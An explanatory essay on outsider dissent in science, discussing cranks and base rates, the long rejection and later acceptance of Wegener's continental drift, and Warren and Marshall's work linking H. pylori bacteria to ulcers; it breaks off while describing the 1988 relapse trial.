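# Outsider dissent against scientific establishments and when it proved right

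## Who counts as an outsider, and what counts as being proved right?

Scientific dissent is the rejection of a claim that most specialists in a field accept. Some dissenters belong to the field, and others come from a different science or from outside science. A few changed what specialists believe. Geologists now teach that continents move, and doctors now treat stomach ulcers with antibiotics, though both ideas met disbelief at first. Far more dissenters were wrong, and few people remember them. Historians, sociologists and philosophers of science have tried to identify what separates the two groups. The same question applies to AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, because some who warned of it early worked outside AI research.

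Outsiders who are right are hard to tell apart from those who are wrong, partly because the same story fits both. James Trefil, a physicist at George Mason University, describes hearing it from people he meets while explaining science to the public. An isolated genius discovers the truth, the scientific establishment ignores him, and recognition comes long after his death. The hero is usually Galileo or Alfred Wegener, who proposed the theory of continental drift, and the person telling the story usually has their own theory about ESP, UFOs or the origin of the universe. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) reports fieldwork among physicists whose theories the mainstream rejects. Galileo came up repeatedly, including in the name of one organisation, the Telesio-Galilei Academy of Science. Telling this story doesn't make someone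 wrong, since a person who had really found something and could not get a hearing would sincerely tell it too. But the story is about how experts treated a person, so it doesn't show whether that person's claim is true.

### The parties to the quarrel

An outsider is someone without training or standing in the field whose view they challenge. Many writers use the word more loosely. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in praise of outsiders, also counts scientists who work away from established institutions or are early in their careers. This broader definition includes Einstein, who was a patent examiner without an academic post in 1905, but the narrower one excludes him because he had studied physics. Whether outsiders make the great breakthroughs therefore depends a good deal on whom the writer counts.

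A dissenter is anyone, inside or outside a field, who rejects what most of its specialists accept. Many dissenters are professors in the field, and many outsiders don't dissent. Most people who have never studied geology, for example, believe the geologists.

Dissent requires a consensus, meaning a position that the great majority of a field's specialists accept at a given time. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, thinks there is no single correct threshold for that majority. He points out that a split of 51 to 49 is a bare majority, while requiring complete agreement would rule out the reported 97% consensus on human-caused climate change. The philosopher Peter Vickers, on OUPblog, sets a high standard for established fact, requiring more than 95% agreement, reached through scientific work, in a large, diverse and international community. He holds that no claim that met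 this standard has ever been overturned. That record depends partly on how high the standard is, since Vickers also judges that the old belief in fixed continents never met it, and a lower standard would give dissenters more victories.

Agreement also comes in different strengths. Scientists may use a theory to make predictions while privately thinking it speculative, and Dellsén calls this an acceptance-consensus when it is widespread. A challenger has less to overcome when specialists treat a theory as a working assumption than when they firmly believe it.

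The establishment is the people and institutions that control a field's journals, jobs, funding and teaching. It usually shares the field's consensus, but it doesn't have to. Dellsén imagines a field whose most influential scientists all support a theory, while a large minority or even a majority doubt it and have little say over what gets published. He thinks it is in some ways natural to call this a consensus too. If consensus depends on how many scientists agree, however, the theory has the establishment's support but not a consensus. A dissenter in that field may have many colleagues who quietly share the same doubts.

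Another kind of dissenter is the crank, who holds to a rejected claim whatever the evidence and without mastering the field. James Smith, a Liverpool merchant who retired in 1855, comes close to a pure case. He believed that pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, is exactly three and one eighth. Rice (2024), in *De Morgan's A Budget of Paradoxes*, recounts how the mathematician Augustus De Morgan tried to show him his errors by letter. Smith's proof began by assuming the value it was supposed to establish. The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton supplied a short demonstration, from the first four books of Euclid, that the true figure is larger. The British Association for the Advancement of Science refused Smith's paper in 1861, but he went on publishing books and pamphlets, and printed De Morgan's private letters in one of them.

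Used loosely, "crank" means anyone scientists call a crank, which settles the matter before anyone has looked at it. Under the stricter definition, which is based on conduct, a crank might hold a true belief, and a careful scientist might dissent for a lifetime, answer every objection, and still be wrong.

### Distance from the field

Amateurs such as Smith, who have no research training in any relevant science, are the furthest from the field they challenge. Experts from other fields are closer. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, describes Wegener as a meteorologist with a degree in astronomy who put forward a theory in geology. Trained insiders who break with their colleagues are the closest. The biologist Lynn Margulis did so over the origin of complex cells, which made her a dissenter but not an outsider.

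The account of expertise in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) makes it easiest to see what changes with distance from a field. For Ballantyne, an expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Amateurs usually lack both. Insiders have both but can still be wrong, because the evidence available at the time may mislead everyone. Experts from another field have real skills, some of which may carry over, but they are also used to being right and bring that confidence with them whether or not their skills apply. Ballantyne calls them trespassers when they pass judgment on matters where they lack competence. He objects to their holding confident opinions on such questions, but not to their looking into them.

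Who counts as an outsider also depends on the question. Ballantyne gives the example of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Research on it draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so nearly everyone who studies it is an outsider to some of the evidence. A scientist can also be an outsider to one field without being an outsider to science. Trefil objects to the picture of Wegener as a lonely outcast on the grounds that Wegener directed one of Germany's major research institutions.

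The fringe of science includes trained scientists as well as amateurs. The Natural Philosophy Alliance is a society that opposes mainstream physics, including relativity and the Big Bang theory. Collins and colleagues found that at least nine of the 23 presenters on the programme of its 2014 conference had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject, and a handful held university posts.

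In *Budget of Paradoxes* (1872), his survey of eccentric books, De Morgan denied that any amateur had succeeded in matters of pure thought. He wrote that every discoverer had been learned in the work of those who came before, and he challenged readers to produce an exception. He did allow that mechanical inventions sometimes escape the rule. Works in Progress opens with amateurs who are possible counterexamples: a draper who first saw bacteria, a clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, and a musician who discovered Uranus. None of the three is a clear case of an untrained person persuading a field to abandon its theory, because the clockmaker falls under De Morgan's exception for mechanical inventions, and the draper and the musician are famous for things they observed.

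### Rejected, ignored or merely disputed

People who complain that science would not listen often fail to distinguish between being rejected and being ignored. Specialists reject a claim when they consider it and judge it wrong, and ignore it when they never seriously consider it. Gradowski sets out a finer scale of six responses. The first is inattention, where specialists have only a vague idea of the theory. The next two are neglect, where they do not see it as a contender, and disregard, where they see that it might be one but still do not take it up. Then come dismissal, which treats the theory as unworthy of further judgment, and outright denial. The last is derision, where specialists find the theory offensive as well as wrong and work to suppress it.

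The difference matters because a considered rejection carries information that silence does not. *Challenging dominant physics paradigms* contrasts cold fusion, which scientists openly tested before the mainstream turned against it, with perpetual motion machines, which they reject automatically. Even an automatic rejection can rest on evidence, in this case the evidence for the conservation of energy. If no specialist has read a theory, there is no such verdict for or against it.

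Claims also move from one condition to the other. Collins and colleagues describe ideas as "past their sell-by date" when scientists once argued over them but lost interest without ever refuting them thoroughly. Their main example is parapsychology, the laboratory study of telepathy and similar powers. Its supporters can say with some justification that scientists never settled the argument, while its critics can answer that decades without a breakthrough count against it.

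Dissent also differs from normal dispute. Dellsén notes that once enough specialists disagree with the majority, there is no longer a consensus to dissent from. A scientist who wins a dispute in an evenly split field is therefore poor evidence about lone dissenters. Strong language can make a normal dispute look like dissent from a consensus. In 2023 dozens of researchers signed a public letter calling integrated information theory, one of several rival theories of consciousness, pseudoscience. Gradowski treats the episode as intolerance between competitors who may not seriously doubt one another's expertise. The theory's supporters were derided, but they were still one party in an unsettled field.

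### What vindication requires

A dissenter is vindicated when specialists later accept the dissenter's claim on the basis of evidence. Popular belief is not enough, because by that standard astrology would qualify. Acceptance must rest on evidence because, as Dellsén observes, scientific communities have sometimes agreed for other reasons. Specialists must also accept what the dissenter said, not a similar claim that admirers later read into the text.

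Scientists who reject a claim that later proves right are not necessarily foolish, because the evidence at the time may be too weak to justify believing it. Trefil argues that scientists of the 1930s and 1940s were right to reject continental drift on the data they had. The general point holds even if he is wrong about that case.

Many celebrated cases are only partial vindications, sometimes because the dissenter reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Galileo was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, but according to Trefil, most of his *Dialogue* on the subject went to an argument from the tides that was completely wrong. An astronomer would have been right to reject that argument.

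Other dissenters are right in part. Wegener's central claim, that continents move, was correct, but geologists adopted a different theory, plate tectonics, in the 1960s. It has a mechanism that his theory lacked, and it drops some of his claims, such as the idea that the average height of the continents increases over time. In *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* (Physics Today), the historian Naomi Oreskes credits more than two dozen scientists with the key work behind plate tectonics.

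Being right by luck deserves the least credit. Luck here means that nothing in the person's reasoning was connected to the truth of the conclusion. Ballantyne says that trespassers who reach the truth are lucky, because they did not respond reliably to the evidence. That is too harsh a judgment of everyone who crosses into another field, but it does describe some people. De Morgan tells of a ragged schoolmaster who announced that he had discovered what the Sun is made of by considering the four elements (fire, air, earth and water). If his answer had happened to match what astronomers later found, he would have been right, but nobody would have had any reason to ask him about the Moon. Galileo's case is different, since he had his telescope observations as well as his argument from the tides.

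### Open problems are another matter

Outsiders have a good record at solving problems that a field agrees it has not solved. Works in Progress reports that between 2001 and 2004, 26 large drug and chemical companies posted 166 unsolved research problems on InnoCentive, a website that reached more than 80,000 scientists. Participants solved 30% of them within six months, and they did better the further their expertise was from the problem's field. A concrete engineer dealt with a long-standing oil contamination problem with a vibration method used in construction.

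The companies had said publicly that they did not know the answer. They wanted one and could test whatever arrived. The concrete engineer did not have to persuade anybody to give up a belief, so this is weak evidence for the lone dissenter, although the essay treats the two cases as similar.

To overturn a consensus, a dissenter has to show that the new claim is right and also that many trained people have misread the evidence. In Dellsén's summary of the historian Thomas Kuhn, researchers doing "normal science" share a paradigm, a set of central theories, methods and model solutions that they use to decide which problems are worth working on and what a solution looks like. Researchers solve open problems within the paradigm, but a claim against the central theories challenges the paradigm itself. Until someone offers a workable alternative, accepting that challenge would mean giving up research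 in the field. Dissenters therefore face a higher bar than people solving posted puzzles, and the success rate for those puzzles cannot serve as a success rate for dissent.

### Thinking about the odds

A smoke alarm in a shared kitchen illustrates three ideas from the study of evidence that help here. Usually when the alarm goes off, somebody has burnt the toast. The base rate is the share of alarms that come from a real fire, and people in the house should go by it until they learn more about a particular alarm. For dissent, the base rate is the share of all claims of a given kind that prove right.

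Next the sleeper looks for signs of a real fire. The alarm is equally loud for toast and fire, so its loudness doesn't help, but a hot door handle helps a great deal because it is far more common with fires. A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears with the real thing than with the false alarm, or with right claims than with wrong ones. Anyone who offers a sign of genius, such as mockery by experts, should also say how often it appears among people who were simply mistaken.

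Survivorship bias is the error of judging from remembered successes while forgetting the failures. Neighbours who remember the night a smoke alarm saved a house, but forget the times burnt toast set it off, may overestimate how reliable it is.

De Morgan wrote his book partly so that readers who had been puzzled by one or two supposed discoverers could see "how they look in the lump". He reviewed every book of this kind that he happened to own. Rice counted 270 publications, more than fifty of them by people who claimed to have squared the circle. De Morgan compared such authors to flies, each insisting that it is bigger than an elephant. One fly alone might be hard to answer, but a thousand flies with a thousand conflicting arguments refute each other. The comparison works best when the theories contradict each other, since at most one of them can then be true. His sample was also skewed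 towards failures, because he left out Copernicus and Galileo on the grounds that everybody already knew about them.

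## Why did geologists reject continental drift for half a century?

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a 31-year-old German meteorologist, told a meeting of the Geological Association in Frankfurt that continents move sideways. He argued that they had once formed a single landmass, and that its pieces had drifted apart, opening the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Most geologists thought that continents and oceans had always been roughly where they are now. Wegener had been reading geology seriously for about four months. In his own field, he had written an admired textbook on the thermodynamics of the atmosphere. He had also spent two years on an expedition to north-east Greenland, flying kites and balloons to study the polar air.

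The idea of continental drift is much older than Wegener. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) traces it to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. Later writers added some evidence from fossils and rocks. Wegener gathered far more. He took most of his evidence from specialists' publications, unlike Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist who inferred planetary near-collisions from ancient myths.

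### The evidence Wegener offered

Wegener's theory began at Christmas 1910, when the colleague who shared his office received a new atlas and the two men noticed that the east coast of South America fits against the west coast of Africa. The fit is better along the edges of the underwater continental shelves than along the shorelines. It could still have been a coincidence, and Wegener did nothing more about it for months.

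In the autumn of 1911 Wegener came across a survey of ancient life and learned that Brazil and Gabon share similar fossil plants and animals from the age of the dinosaurs. Geologists already knew this, and explained it with land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener thought that was physically impossible, because surveyors had found that the crust floats on denser material, a principle called isostasy. When the climatologist Wladimir Köppen advised him to stay closer to his own subject, Wegener replied that a continent cannot sink, because it is lighter than whatever it floats on. He reasoned that if the lands had once been joined, they must have moved apart.

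Rock formations also matched across the Atlantic. Belts of folded mountains stop at the coast on one side and continue on the other.

Wegener's best evidence came from ancient climates, which he was well qualified to judge. Glaciers had left debris and scratched bedrock in Australia, South Africa, India and South America during the Permian period, more than 250 million years ago. If the continents had always been where they are now, ice must have covered most of the southern hemisphere, yet the northern hemisphere had no confirmed glacial deposits of that age. When Wegener put the continents back together, the ice covered an area no larger than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages, around a South Pole near the tip of Africa.

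### The objections

Critics' strongest objections were to the forces that Wegener thought moved the continents. Many mountain ranges lie along the western edges of continents or the edges facing the equator. As *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* explains, Wegener took them to be the crumpled front edges of moving continents, so he needed forces pushing west and towards the equator. He proposed tidal forces and a slight push away from the poles caused by the Earth's rotation. In 1924 the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys attacked both. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, concede that a few calculations were enough to show these forces were far too weak. Jeffreys also argued from earthquake waves that the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, was too stiff for continents to move through.

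Wegener had made it look easier than it was for continents to move through the ocean floor. He relied on measurements from 1906 that seemed to show that ocean-floor rock melts at a temperature 200 to 300°C lower than continental rock, so the floor could still be fluid around solid continents. Later experiments showed that most continental rock melts first. Wegener had dropped the claim by the 1922 edition of his book, the one that was translated into several languages.

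Supporters of continental drift had an answer to the objection that rock was too stiff for continents to move. Scandinavia has been rising ever since its ice sheet melted, so the material underneath must flow. In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes describes their argument that rock can be rigid during an earthquake and still give way under a small force that lasts for millions of years. This explained how continents could move, but not what force pushed them sideways.

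Wegener also wrongly thought that Greenland had separated from Europe during the recent ice ages, partly because mammoths and other steppe animals had lived in central Europe then, which suggested to him that no ocean lay nearby. If the separation was that recent, Greenland should still have been moving away at about two metres a year. He said that longitude readings from successive expeditions were consistent with this, and geographers criticised him heavily for it. An international longitude project between 1925 and 1933 found no significant movement. The real rate is about two centimetres a year, too slow for those instruments to detect.

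Others disputed the fit of the continents. In *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, the palaeontologist Schuchert (1928) reported gaps of up to 1,500 miles in Wegener's reconstruction. When Schuchert joined Newfoundland to Ireland and Brazil to Africa, Central America ended up 1,200 miles from South America.

Schuchert also helped to rescue the rival explanation, land bridges. In April 1931 he asked the geologist Bailey Willis to help him show how these bridges might have risen and then sunk. They proposed narrow strips of land, like today's Isthmus of Panama, which mountain-building forces had pushed up and which later subsided. Oreskes points out that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. Many geologists accepted them anyway, and drift lost one of its main arguments in North America. Fano and Macchia note that the strips did not explain why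 rock formations match across an ocean.

### New York, 1926

On 15 November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a discussion of continental drift in New York. The papers appeared two years later as a 240-page book, *Theory of continental drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and Chamberlin, 1928). One speaker, Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago, listed eighteen objections, but at least five of the 14 contributors listed in the book, including Wegener himself, had argued for moving continents in some form. Even so, writers often describe the event as the moment when American geologists turned on Wegener.

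*American Intransigence* (2007) argues that Americans had discussed drift extensively before the 1926 meeting, and that the meeting mattered much less than the book. It blames the final, contemptuous rejection on a few senior geologists who ignored foreign opinion, and above all on the land-bridge articles by Willis and Schuchert, which it dates to 1932.

Opinion abroad was more mixed. In 1922 an anonymous reviewer in *Nature* wrote that, if the theory held up, the change in thinking might resemble the one that followed Copernicus. Émile Argand in Switzerland used drift to explain how the Alps and the mountains of Asia had formed. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed in 1929 that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the mantle, which carry the continents along. Geologists now accept a version of his idea. But the theory also had opponents abroad, such as Jeffreys, who was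 English, and supporters in America, the strongest of whom was Reginald Daly, a professor at Harvard.

Daly also persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington to send Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, to South America in 1923 to check whether its rocks matched Africa's as closely as Wegener said. They did, and du Toit published the results in 1927. His fuller case for drift, *Our Wandering Continents*, followed in 1937 and had little effect in North America.

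### Was it the missing mechanism?

Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected continental drift because it clashed with how they believed science should work. The usual explanation is that Wegener had no plausible mechanism for the movement of continents, but she says this is false. Scientists debated several mechanisms in detail, and many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the answer, yet opposition in the United States did not weaken.

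Geologists favoured the method of multiple working hypotheses, which required them to consider several explanations and use observations to choose between them. To them, Wegener seemed to have picked his answer first and collected support for it afterwards. When the seismologist Harry Fielding Reid reviewed Wegener's book in 1922, he grouped drift with earlier failed attempts to deduce the features of the Earth from a hypothesis.

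Oreskes adds two more technical commitments that made drift hard to accept. American surveyors had predicted gravity across the United States very accurately by assuming that the crust consists of blocks that differ in density but all reach the same depth. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it unevenly, which did not fit that model. Geologists also interpreted the past by comparing it with the present, for example by inferring ancient climates from fossils. If the continents had been arranged differently, land in the tropics might not have had tropical animals, and those comparisons would be less reliable.

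Other scholars think that physics mattered more. The philosophers Weber and Šešelja, whom Pellegrini quotes and disagrees with, hold that scientists had a positive reason to oppose Wegener because accepted physics made his theory implausible. That is a stronger objection than the lack of a known cause. Geologists accepted ice ages long before they could explain them, but Wegener's theory required continents to push through solid ocean floor. Frederick Vine, whose work later helped establish drift, also wrote in 1966 that the lack of a plausible mechanism had been one of the main obstacles throughout.

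Chamberlin is also a problematic example of American method. His father, T. C. Chamberlin, had named the method of multiple working hypotheses. Fano and Macchia cite the philosopher Ronald Giere, who thinks the son was defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed and paid little attention to his father's advice about method.

Physics gave geologists in every country a reason to doubt Wegener, which can explain why most of them did not accept drift in the 1920s. Oreskes's account explains more convincingly why Americans were so much angrier than Europeans, who had read the same physics.

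### Was it reasonable to say no in 1926?

Trefil's defence of the scientists who rejected drift can be roughly checked against Fano and Macchia's estimate of how likely drift should have looked in the 1930s. They start with a probability of 5%, because the theory was speculative and went against settled ways of doing geology. They then judge that the climate, fossil and rock evidence were each nine times as likely if the continents had moved as if they had not, and the fit of the coastlines a little over twice as likely. Against drift, they judge that the lack of direct evidence of movement was nine times as likely if the continents were fixed, and the American gravity data a little over twice as likely. Multiplying these ratios makes the combined evidence 81 times as likely if the continents had moved, which raises the probability of drift from 5% to 81%. They conclude that rejecting drift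 was not rational.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that the two philosophers chose themselves. A geologist who believed in land bridges would have expected similar fossils on both sides of an ocean even if the continents had never moved. Raising the chance of finding such fossils without drift from the philosophers' 10% to 50% lowers the final figure to 46%. If the geologist instead accepted the 10% but thought the physical case against drift was ten times as strong as the philosophers allow, the final figure would be 30%. Their calculation also applies to the 1930s, not to 1926, when du Toit had not yet published his comparison of the two coasts and Holmes had not proposed his currents.

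Some of the evidence seemed to contradict continental drift. Geologists then took a deposit near Boston for glacial debris from the Carboniferous period, just before the Permian, but Wegener's map for that period put Boston on the equator. He and Köppen replied in 1924 that either the date or the glacial origin must be wrong, which would have looked like an excuse to doubters. The date was wrong, but geologists did not assign the deposit to a much older period until after 1982.

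So it was reasonable in 1926 to disbelieve Wegener, but not to dismiss him. Fano and Macchia's weaker conclusion, that drift was at least worth pursuing, holds under all of these numbers. A 30% chance of transforming geology justified the cost of du Toit's trip and more like it. Wegener had also shown some of the signs of sound dissent, such as naming a measurement that could test his theory and dropping a claim that had failed.

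### What changed minds

The first important new evidence came from magnetism preserved in old rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that alignment. The field is level near the equator and steep near the poles, so the angle recorded in a rock shows the latitude where it formed. Physicists can measure rocks of different ages from one continent and plot where the magnetic pole appears to have been over time. If continents never move, every continent should give the same path.

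Two British groups, led by P. M. S. Blackett and Keith Runcorn, did much of this work in the 1950s. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley, in *The Zebra Pattern*, recalls that the first published comparison of European and North American paths, in 1957, showed a gap about as large as the opening of the Atlantic would produce. Runcorn had first thought that only the pole had moved. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, the gap persuaded him to accept drift, but most geologists did not know the technique well enough to appreciate the result. Geologists also had good reasons for caution. Morley had found that banging some of his own samples on a table could change their magnetic direction by up to 90 degrees, and results from older rocks were confusing.

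The next step removed the problem of continents ploughing through the ocean floor. Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that hot mantle rises at mid-ocean ridges, forms new floor there, and pushes the older floor outwards until it sinks at deep trenches, with the continents riding along. Robert Dietz named this sea-floor spreading in 1961. Hess had little proof, and he called his 1962 paper "an essay in geopoetry", according to a presentation from the European Geosciences Union (EGU).

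The evidence that tested seafloor spreading was already in print. In 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a magnetic map of the north-east Pacific floor that showed long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, which nobody could explain. Morley read Dietz's paper in December 1962 and saw how the stripes could form. The Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, swapping north and south. New floor at a ridge takes on the field's current direction, then moves away on both sides. After the next reversal, the floor that forms behind it takes on the opposite direction.

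Morley could not get the idea published. Morley (1986), in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting*, says that *Nature* turned it down for lack of room. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* kept it all summer and then rejected it, passing on a referee's remark that such an idea was better suited to a cocktail party than a serious journal. Days later, on 7 September 1963, *Nature* published the same explanation by two Cambridge geophysicists, Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*. They also had a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean. Its magnetism was hard to explain if the whole sea floor was magnetized in the same direction, but a model with blocks about 20 kilometres wide, magnetized in alternating directions, fitted better. They suggested that roughly half of all ocean crust has reversed magnetism.

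If they were right, the stripes should run parallel to the ridges, with a matching pattern on each side. Vine (1966), in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, admitted that there was very little concrete evidence for the idea in 1963. Then an aerial survey along 58 parallel lines across the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, found stripes arranged symmetrically about the ridge's centre. Vine also compared the stripes with the dates of past reversals, which other scientists had worked out from lava on land. The stripes fitted those dates if the floor had spread steadily, by about one centimetre a year on each side of the Reykjanes Ridge and 4.4 centimetres in part of the Pacific. The spreading had looked erratic under an earlier list of reversals, but most of the irregularity disappeared when scientists discovered a short reversal missing from that list. Vine remarked that he and his co-author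 could have predicted it if they had trusted their theory more.

According to Eos, geologists and geophysicists were still divided over whether continents move when they met in New York in November 1966. Over the next two years Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, showed that the Earth's surface behaves like a set of rigid plates sliding over a sphere. By the early 1970s this theory, plate tectonics, was the basis of earth science.

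Some scientists still rejected continental drift after most had accepted it. Pellegrini cites one who wrote in 1972 that the continents had almost certainly not moved relative to one another. He also cites a survey in which geologists' acceptance of the theory had little to do with how well they knew the new research. He concludes that evidence alone cannot explain the change, and puts more weight on a long contest between people who pictured a fixed Earth and people who pictured a changing one. He is probably right that many geologists followed colleagues they trusted. But that contest had gone on for centuries, and it is hard to see why it would have ended within a few years of the magnetic surveys unless they were the main reason.

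Wegener was right that the continents had once been joined, that land bridges of continental rock could not have sunk to the ocean floor, and that the southern ice had surrounded a single pole. He was wrong about what moved the continents and when Greenland broke away. In 1912 he suggested that the Atlantic floor keeps tearing open along its central ridge as hot material rises from below, an idea close to sea-floor spreading, but he later abandoned it.

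Trained geophysicists settled the question, using equipment that did not exist in Wegener's lifetime. The magnetometer used for the Pacific map came from a wartime device for detecting submarines, and the United States Navy paid for much of the survey work at sea. Wegener had died in November 1930, at 50, while returning from a supply trip to a research station in the middle of the Greenland ice sheet.

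## How did bacteria come to be accepted as a cause of ulcers?

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In the early 1980s most doctors thought excess stomach acid, often due to stress, caused them. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Western Australia, and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor at the same hospital, came to suspect a bacterium. They published their main evidence in 1984, and ten years later an American expert panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with it. Geologists had taken half a century to accept continental drift, but doctors could test the new claim much more directly, by killing the bacteria and seeing whether the ulcers came back.

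Warren and Marshall were dissenters with little standing among the specialists who treated ulcers, but neither was strictly an outsider. Warren had been interested in diseased stomach tissue since 1972, and Marshall was working in the hospital's gastroenterology department.

### Why acid seemed to explain ulcers

The acid theory had a slogan, "No acid, no ulcer", which PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #1* credits to Dragutin Schwarz. It also had good evidence from trials of cimetidine, a drug sold as Tagamet that reduces how much acid the stomach makes. In *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978), a double-blind trial with 85 patients, ulcers healed within six weeks in 84% of those who took the drug and 38% of those given a placebo. Ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking cimetidine, but doctors blamed an underlying tendency to ulcers that the drug did not change.

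Medical students also learned that bacteria could not grow in a normal stomach because the acid would quickly kill them. Yet pathologists had reported spiral bacteria there several times. Marshall listed these reports in one of the two letters that make up Warren and Marshall (1983), *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis*. In 1940 two American researchers found the bacteria in 37% of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed, but took them for harmless opportunists living near ulcers and tumours. In 1954 another researcher, Palmer, examined 1,140 biopsies and found none. He had not used a silver stain, which makes the bacteria much easier to see. His large study was therefore poor evidence that they were absent, but few people looked again for twenty years.

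### What Warren and Marshall saw

In June 1979 Warren noticed a thin blue line on the surface of a badly inflamed stomach biopsy and thought he could see bacteria in it. In *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori*, Warren (1999) recalls that his colleagues disagreed until he tried a silver stain, which showed vast numbers of bacteria. Earlier pathologists had mostly seen tissue from operations or corpses, and it was often already decaying. Warren had better samples because by the 1970s doctors could pass a flexible fibre-optic tube, called an endoscope, down a patient's throat and take small, fresh pieces of tissue.

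Over the next three years Warren found the bacteria in 135 biopsies. They were almost always present when a patient had active gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining in which white blood cells called neutrophils invade the tissue. He often found them in inactive gastritis too, though rarely in large numbers, and seldom found any where there was no inflammation. He also checked 20 old samples that had been filed as normal. Only one contained the bacteria, and on a second look it showed gastritis too.

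Marshall joined him in 1981, when he needed a research project. The next year they studied 100 patients referred for endoscopy. They took samples from lining that looked intact, away from any ulcer, to avoid simply finding germs growing in a wound. Separate departments recorded the symptoms, endoscopy findings and laboratory results, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until a statistician had all the data.

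Growing the bacteria took some luck. The laboratory threw away the first 34 cultures after two days, as it did with ordinary samples. Then a plate stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday, and colonies appeared. Researchers later named the species *Helicobacter pylori*.

Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis*, reported bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including all 13 with a duodenal ulcer and 18 of the 22 with a stomach ulcer. Four patients had both kinds of ulcer, so 27 of the 31 ulcer patients carried the bacteria, compared with 31 of the 69 patients without an ulcer. Infection was therefore only about twice as common in patients with an ulcer as in those without one. The link with gastritis was far stronger, as only two of the 31 samples without inflammation contained bacteria.

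In his 1983 letter, Marshall wrote that the bacteria had not been proved to cause disease. In their 1984 paper, he and Warren wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, although they believed that the bacteria probably contributed to ulcers.

### A way round the gastroenterologists

In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterological Society turned down Marshall's submission to its annual meeting. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*, Marshall remembers that reviewers ranked it among the worst of the year and that the organisers would not even let him put up a poster.

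Microbiologists were much more interested. David McGechie, who worked at another Perth-area hospital, had been invited to a workshop in Brussels on *Campylobacter*, a group of bacteria resembling the new one. He suggested that Marshall present the work there and gave him the home phone number of Martin Skirrow, a leading British authority on the group. After the workshop, several microbiologists began finding the bacteria in their own patients.

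Skirrow also helped to get the 1984 paper published. *The Lancet* had printed the two letters in June 1983, but its editor held up the full study for months. Warren said this was because the editor could not find reviewers who believed it. Skirrow's laboratory did a short series of its own and sent the results to the journal, which published the paper unaltered two weeks later.

The philosopher Paul Thagard calls this route an "epistemic end run", after the American football play in which a runner goes round the defence. In *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997), he argues that the theory won through a combination of instruments, experiments and social contacts, none of which would have been enough alone. Marshall needed an introduction to reach Skirrow, but Skirrow's laboratory then had to find the bacteria for itself. With endoscopes and microscopes, even people who thought Marshall and Warren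 were wrong could see the bacteria. Some researchers set out to refute the link with ulcers but confirmed it, which is hard to explain if the theory spread only through friendships and influence.

### What Marshall's self-infection showed

Critics could still say that the gastritis came first and that the bacteria then moved into the damaged tissue. To answer them, Marshall had to infect a healthy stomach. He tried guinea pigs, rabbits and mice, but the bacteria did not grow in them, and an experiment with piglets failed when the animals grew too big for his endoscopes.

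In July 1984, after an endoscopy had found no bacteria in his stomach, Barry Marshall drank a culture of them. Within about a week he was vomiting and his breath smelt putrid. A biopsy on the tenth day showed that the bacteria had colonised his stomach and that its lining was inflamed, and on the fourteenth day he began taking an antibiotic. Thagard reports that the symptoms went within 24 hours, while the Lasker Foundation says that he already seemed to be recovering when he started it.

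The experiment followed a standard procedure in microbiology, in which researchers take a microbe from a sick animal, give it to a healthy one and see whether the same disease develops. It showed that the bacteria could cause gastritis in one man, but not that they cause ulcers, because Marshall never developed an ulcer. The Discover headline *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* is wrong about this. Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, also infected himself and got chronic gastritis that took years to cure, so Marshall's result was not a fluke.

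### The trial that tested the theory

If the bacteria caused ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from returning. Marshall and his colleagues began to test this in April 1985 on 100 patients with both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. The result could have disproved the theory, whereas the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg kept denying that HIV causes AIDS as the evidence against his view grew.

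In *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988) randomly assigned patients to eight weeks of cimetidine or a bismuth compound that kills the bacteria. For the first ten days, each patient also took the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. After the eight weeks, treatment stopped and doctors looked for new ulcers over the next 12 months.

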